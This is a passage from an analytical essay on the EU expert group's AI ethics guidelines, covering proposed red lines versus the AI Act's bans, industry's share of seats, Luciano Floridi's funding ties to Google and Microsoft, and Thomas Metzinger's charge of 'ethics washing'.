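| Research on autonomous weapons | A concern; support for Parliament's resolution | No ban: the Act does not cover purely military systems |
| Citizen scoring | A concern, with many conditions | Ban on social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment, by public or private bodies |
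| Automated facial identification | A concern unless the law or core values clearly justify it | Ban on real-time use by police in public places, with exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack |
| AI in disguise | People must know, or be able to check | No ban, but a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious |

Citizen scoring is the only one of the four that the Act comes close to banning. For facial identification, it prohibits only live use by police in public spaces. Police can still run recorded footage through face-recognition software, subject to the rules for high-risk systems. The legislators chose disclosure for covert AI, much as the group had in its draft.

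There is not enough evidence to credit the 2018 workshops with the bans. By 2021 the Commission had heard similar demands from many sources, and no document discussed here shows that it used Metzinger and Bergmann's list. The Act does show that banning particular uses was politically possible in Europe, even with industry still involved in the discussions.

### Self-improving AI since the draft

Floridi praised the 2021 proposal for avoiding "any sci-fi speculations about AI". That description fits the Act that followed three years later less well. Recital 110, in the preamble, names risks that the most capable general-purpose models might pose, including problems of control and models that copy themselves or train other models. The Act requires developers of such models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It does not deal with artificial consciousness, the example Floridi singled out, but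 it includes something close to the draft's third example.

By 2026 the leading AI companies were using AI to write most of their code and do a growing share of their research, and self-improvement had become a common subject of policy debate. But people still choose the goals and steer much of that work. The draft was about a more extreme case, in which AGI would design its own successors unsupervised.

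The term "red lines" is also in use again, with a wider meaning. In September 2025 The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, helped launch a campaign asking governments to agree on enforceable limits for AI. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) covers loss of control over AI alongside autonomous weapons and human rights. In 2018 the expert group had put Metzinger's red lines and its long-term concerns in separate sections, and its members fought over them separately.

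## Industry seats, Floridi's funding and the charge of ethics washing

About half of the people the Commission chose to write its ethics guidelines worked for companies or their trade associations, though the exact share varies by source and date.

| Count | People | Industry | Share | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klöver and Fanta, companies only | 52 | 23 | 44% | Include four ethicists and ten consumer and civil rights organisations |
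| Klöver and Fanta, with trade associations | 52 | 26 | 50% | As above |
| EUobserver | 56 | 26 | 46% | 21 academics, six civil society organisations, three public agencies |
| Breton, for the Commission | 50 | 23 | 46% | 17 academics, six from civil society, four from public bodies |

Klöver and Fanta counted the original members. EUobserver's total of 56 members evidently includes later replacements, since the Commission appointed 52 and the group ended with 50. Breton's figures are for that final group.

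The two figures of 23 probably cover different groups. Klöver and Fanta excluded trade associations. Breton most likely counted them as industry, since his only other categories were academia, civil society and public bodies. If he did, industry finished with three fewer seats than it had at the start.

Industry did not have a majority by any of these counts. Under the European Commission's call for applications, a simple majority of members would decide any vote. With 52 members, a majority was 27 votes, one more than the companies and associations had together.

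In its call for applications, the Commission planned a group of up to 30 members, which the 26 from industry would nearly have filled. It invited consumer organisations, trade unions and religious bodies to apply, as well as companies. It set no quotas and promised only a "balanced representation" of expertise and interests as far as possible. EUobserver reports, without giving numbers, that the Commission's internal documents initially provided for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones.

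### Complaints about the seats

Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC called the group "too industry-dominated" and found it remarkable that it had no academic expert on data protection. Klöver and Fanta counted three links between the group and the software company SAP: one of SAP's employees was a member, the company was represented through DigitalEurope, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board.

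Thiébault Weber represented the European Trade Union Confederation, which got its seat only after a member union gave one up. He told EUobserver that six people for the whole of civil society was "very, very low", and that nobody knew the criteria for choosing members. The Commission had published criteria, but most were general, such as relevant experience and good English, so it was impossible to tell from them why it chose one qualified applicant over another.

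DigitalEurope denied that the group favoured industry, and its director, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, praised the group's diversity. The companies didn't win every argument. Google's representative, Jacob Uszkoreit, proposed copying part of Google's ethics guidelines into the group's text, according to EUobserver's sources, and other members refused. Sabine Köszegi, a professor in Vienna, said the wording was fine but Google's conduct was not. The members also argued over whether to draft in Google Docs, and chose another system.

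Breton defended the group's composition in January 2022, in answer to a question from the European Parliament. He wrote that the group had to advise on investment and policy as well as ethics, and that even the Guidelines covered much more than ethics. He said the Commission therefore needed enough companies to represent different types, sizes and sectors.

This is a good reason to appoint many companies, since a hospital supplier and a car maker face different problems with AI. But the people affected by AI are just as varied, and the same reasoning would have justified separate seats for patients, tenants, job applicants and warehouse workers. Breton did not explain why breadth mattered more among companies than among the people affected.

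The imbalance may have affected what the group noticed. *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (Veale, 2020) criticised the group's second report for its treatment of representation and expertise, and for failing to acknowledge the power that comes with controlling digital infrastructure. A group that included several infrastructure owners might well overlook that power, although academics and officials often do too.

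### Floridi's ties to technology companies

Floridi counts as an academic when seats are classified by employer. EUobserver also looked at funding and found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with financial ties to large technology companies. These ties vary in importance. For example, a grant to one department of a technical university may have nothing to do with a colleague who sits on an EU committee.

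Floridi's ties to industry were closer. Google and Microsoft funded the Digital Ethics Lab he headed at Oxford. In a paper on AI principles published while he was in the expert group, he declared direct funding from Google and Facebook. In 2019 he joined Google's new advisory council on the responsible development of AI. A public outcry led Google to cancel the council a week after announcing it.

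Google had already appointed him in 2014 to an advisory council on the "right to be forgotten", which lets Europeans ask search engines to remove certain results about them. Google's chairman and its chief legal officer were also members, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Luciano Floridi appointed to Google's Advisory Council*.

Floridi's work with Microsoft overlapped with the drafting of the Guidelines. According to *Defining A New Ethics for the Digital Age*, a University of Oxford case study for the UK's national assessment of research, he wrote the foreword to a document on the company's vision for AI published in December 2018. The draft Guidelines came out the same month. Oxford sought credit for Floridi's influence on Microsoft, citing the foreword as evidence and quoting a Microsoft director who said his work had "tremendously contributed to our own thinking". Critics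 saw this kind of relationship as a conflict of interest.

The amounts are mostly unknown. Williams (2019), in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, used freedom of information requests to show that Oxford had received at least £17 million from Google, much of it for technical research. The Oxford Internet Institute, where Floridi worked, said that only a small proportion of its money came from business, but refused to say how much each Google grant was worth.

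In January 2017, Floridi and two colleagues, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, published an article arguing that EU data law gave people no right to an explanation of automated decisions. According to Williams, Google then gave the three a grant to work on the principles behind auditing such decisions. The institute said the money paid for a workshop inside Google.

Google's grant came after the article, so it cannot have bought the article's conclusion, though Google may have liked what it read. But the article was about what the law said, and a company that wanted to avoid explaining its decisions would have had little reason to welcome the 2018 recommendation by Floridi and the rest of the AI4People committee that people be able to get such explanations.

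### Disclosure and selection

Floridi told EUobserver that he did all his research and advisory work "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders". He had disclosed at the end of his May 2019 article on the Guidelines that Google Europe had paid for some of his research and that Google was also a member of the expert group. He disclosed his seat on the cancelled Google council in another article two weeks later.

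The Commission was less open. It refused to show EUobserver the declarations of interests from people who applied in a personal capacity, because they contained personal data. Floridi was probably one of those applicants. Breton said that officials scrutinised the declarations, but outsiders can't tell what Floridi declared or how officials assessed it. He applied in spring 2018, so his application could not have mentioned a council that Google set up the following year.

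Mohamed Abdalla, a University of Toronto researcher who has compared the lobbying of technology and tobacco companies, told EUobserver that money "does not necessarily change someone's viewpoint". He was worried about selection instead, since academics who are critical of the companies are less likely to apply for posts that the companies fund.

Suppose there are a hundred researchers, half of them friendly to the industry and half hostile. A company offers twenty grants, and only friendly researchers apply. The winners hire assistants, publish more and become better known, so an official looking for experts with "proven and relevant competence" finds them first. The official's list then has more friendly researchers than hostile ones, even though none of them changed an opinion to please the company.

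Floridi's assurance that nobody influenced him may be true and still not answer this argument. But Abdalla was describing the field as a whole. Applying the argument to Floridi would require knowing whether he would have been less prominent without company money, and there is no good evidence on that. Funding also doesn't reliably predict a member's position. Access Now, for example, takes money from technology companies, and it pushed for regulation and red lines.

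### Metzinger's charge

Thomas Metzinger made the most damaging criticism of the Guidelines in an article for the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel in April 2019, just after they appeared. Its title called them "ethics washing" made in Europe. The term was already in use, and had appeared in the subtitle of Wagner's 2018 essay *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Also in April 2019, Metzinger explained the term to a conference of university leaders, saying that companies "organise and cultivate ethical debates" to delay or avoid regulation, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019).

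His main example there was a new AI ethics centre at the Technical University of Munich, to which Facebook had given $7.5 million. The centre's head, Christoph Lütge, replied that it had no obligation to Facebook and that the outcome is what counts, whatever the company's motives.

In the newspaper article extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Metzinger called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". He argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that reliable AI will make a dishonest company better at being dishonest. He thought the phrase served to develop future markets, with ethics as decoration for an investment strategy. The Guidelines' definition answers part of the objection because it also covers people and processes, but the label is likely to end up on the product.

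Metzinger repeated his concession from March, writing that the text was a compromise "of which I am not proud" but still the best in the world on its subject. The text could be the best available and still help companies delay a law.

A year later Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh criticised the Commission in Tagesspiegel Background, writing that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They also complained that the Commission had ignored the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for each major European university. Metzinger represented the European University Association, which has about 850 member universities, so companies were not the only members of the group with something to gain.

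### Floridi's defence

Floridi cited Metzinger's newspaper article in his own May 2019 article in Nature Machine Intelligence. He reduced the criticisms of the Guidelines to two: that they were weak because nobody would enforce them, and that they were unhelpful because they were too general and so many similar documents already existed.

He answered the first by describing what ethics can do alongside law. It can help shape new legislation, for example on facial recognition, or provide guidance until that legislation exists. It can help interpret existing law, such as the GDPR. It can also set a higher standard than the law. A hospital may be legally free to leave a medical decision entirely to an algorithm and still be wrong to do so. No law requires a company to design heating software that minimises environmental harm, but it would be good if the company did.

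Floridi calls this last function "soft ethics". It applies once an organisation has complied with the law, because legal rules do not specify how to act well within them. He also warned that regulation could sometimes be premature or stifle valuable innovation, and that an ethical approach would be more flexible in those cases.

Soft ethics is a sensible account of what a decent company does in a well-regulated field, but AI in 2019 was only partly regulated. Data protection and discrimination law applied to it, but much of what the AI Act now requires was still voluntary. Where there is no law, an ethical code has to take its place, and a company can ignore the code without penalty. Metzinger complained about this. Floridi replied that the Guidelines would help to inform legislation, which was still a prediction at the time.

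On the second criticism, he conceded that the Guidelines weren't very original but said originality would have been worrying after half a century of debate. He saw the problem as too much choice. With more than 70 sets of AI principles in circulation, a company could choose from a "supermarket of principles" whichever set justified what it was already doing. He argued that an authoritative European standard would give everyone the same benchmark.

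A shared standard makes ethics shopping easier to spot, but less so when the standard leaves difficult choices to the company, as the Guidelines do with trade-offs between requirements. Two firms can claim to follow the Guidelines and still settle a conflict between accuracy and privacy in opposite ways.

Floridi did not respond to the complaints about who wrote the text or what they took out. He mentioned that the members came from academia, civil society and industry, but did not give the proportions or discuss the red lines.

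### Bluewashing and lobbying

Later that month, Floridi came closer to Metzinger's concerns in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (Floridi, 2019), which lists five ways organisations abuse ethics. One is shopping for principles, and two others each cover part of what Metzinger called ethics washing.

"Ethics bluewashing", the digital version of greenwashing, means making misleading claims or taking superficial measures to look more ethical than one is. Floridi's examples include setting up advisory groups that are "powerless or insufficiently critical". "Ethics lobbying" means exploiting ethics to "delay, revise, replace, or avoid good and necessary legislation", which is nearly the same as Metzinger's definition of ethics washing. Floridi warned that even a temporary delay can do much damage, in response to the view that such lobbying is bound to fail because legislation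 catches up sooner or later.

In a footnote, he gave three examples of the debates he meant, including those over the closure of Google's advisory council and the Guidelines themselves. He disclosed his part in both but didn't say whether either was a case of abuse. In the main text, he presented the Guidelines as a remedy for ethics shopping.

Distinguishing bluewashing from lobbying is useful because the two charges need different evidence. Showing bluewashing would require comparing what a company said about the Guidelines with what it did, while showing lobbying would require looking at what happened to the law. Floridi's remedy for bluewashing was transparency, which fits badly with the Commission's later refusal to release the members' declarations.

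### Whether the Guidelines delayed or weakened the law

The EU later adopted a binding law, the AI Act, so anyone who hoped that a voluntary code would permanently prevent legislation was disappointed.

The evidence for a delay is weaker than it first looks. Klöver and Fanta reported that the expert group broke off its discussion of laws in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the Guidelines in time, and that DigitalEurope and its companies benefited from the pause. But the Commission's call, issued before any company had a seat in the group, had already put ethics before policy advice and scheduled the Recommendations for summer 2019. The group delivered them that June.

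The pause may have done harm by leaving the members little time to agree on regulation. Pachl, who shared responsibility for that part with Bonefeld-Dahl, later told EUobserver the result was "rather watered-down".

The Commission moved fairly quickly. In February 2020, ten months after the Guidelines, its White Paper proposed that high-risk AI systems should pass an assessment before anyone could sell them in Europe. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh called this the strongest proposal in the document but complained that the Commission had written it without consulting the group. If so, industry's seats on the group gave companies little direct control over the plans for legislation.

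Academic studies of the documents lend more support to a subtler version of the charge. Evers, in *Talking Past Each Other?* (2024), compared what the Commission, Google and Microsoft wrote about ethical AI between 2017 and 2023. While the rules were voluntary, all three used much the same language and avoided the underlying conflicts. Once binding law looked likely, they revealed their real preferences, which differed. Their earlier agreement on ethics had been easy to reach, but it did not stop the Commission from proposing rules that the companies wanted to change. Evers studied only two companies and acknowledges that other causes may have contributed to the shift.

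Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, call the term an "empty signifier" and reject the idea that it is nonsense. An empty signifier is a phrase left open so that groups with conflicting aims can unite behind it. "Sustainability", for example, appeals both to people who want green growth and to people who want less growth. In the Guidelines, lawyers could support AI that was lawful, ethicists AI that was ethical, and industry AI that was robust. The coalition was politically useful and prepared the way for the AI Act. But Stamboliev and Christiaens conclude that industry's demands dominated it, leaving ethicists to choose between approving what companies did and openly fighting them.

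They base this on a close reading of the texts, which can't show who insisted on what in the meetings. They also treat ethics and industry as separate camps, though they admit the boundary is blurred in practice. Floridi, an academic ethicist with company funding, is an obvious example.

When the Commission wrote the law, it left out societal and environmental well-being, a requirement the group had agreed on, as "too vague for a legal act", EUobserver reports. Metzinger had called the Guidelines "deliberately vague". The vagueness had held the coalition together, but whether or not anyone intended it, it also gave the Commission a reason to drop the requirement.

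Companies also had more direct ways to weaken the Act. In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, accused the large technology firms of covertly "defanging" the Act. Siemens helped to roll back parts of the law in 2026, weeks before the EU made the company's chair its AI envoy, according to *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* (Stan, 2026). By then the companies were arguing over the content of a statute, and a voluntary code from 2019 was of little use to them.

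The EU still uses voluntary rules alongside binding ones. In 2025, it introduced a code of practice that makers of general-purpose AI models can sign. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Alvaro Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) compared the code with the Guidelines and the Act, and warned that technology companies were becoming joint stewards of the rules they were supposed to follow.
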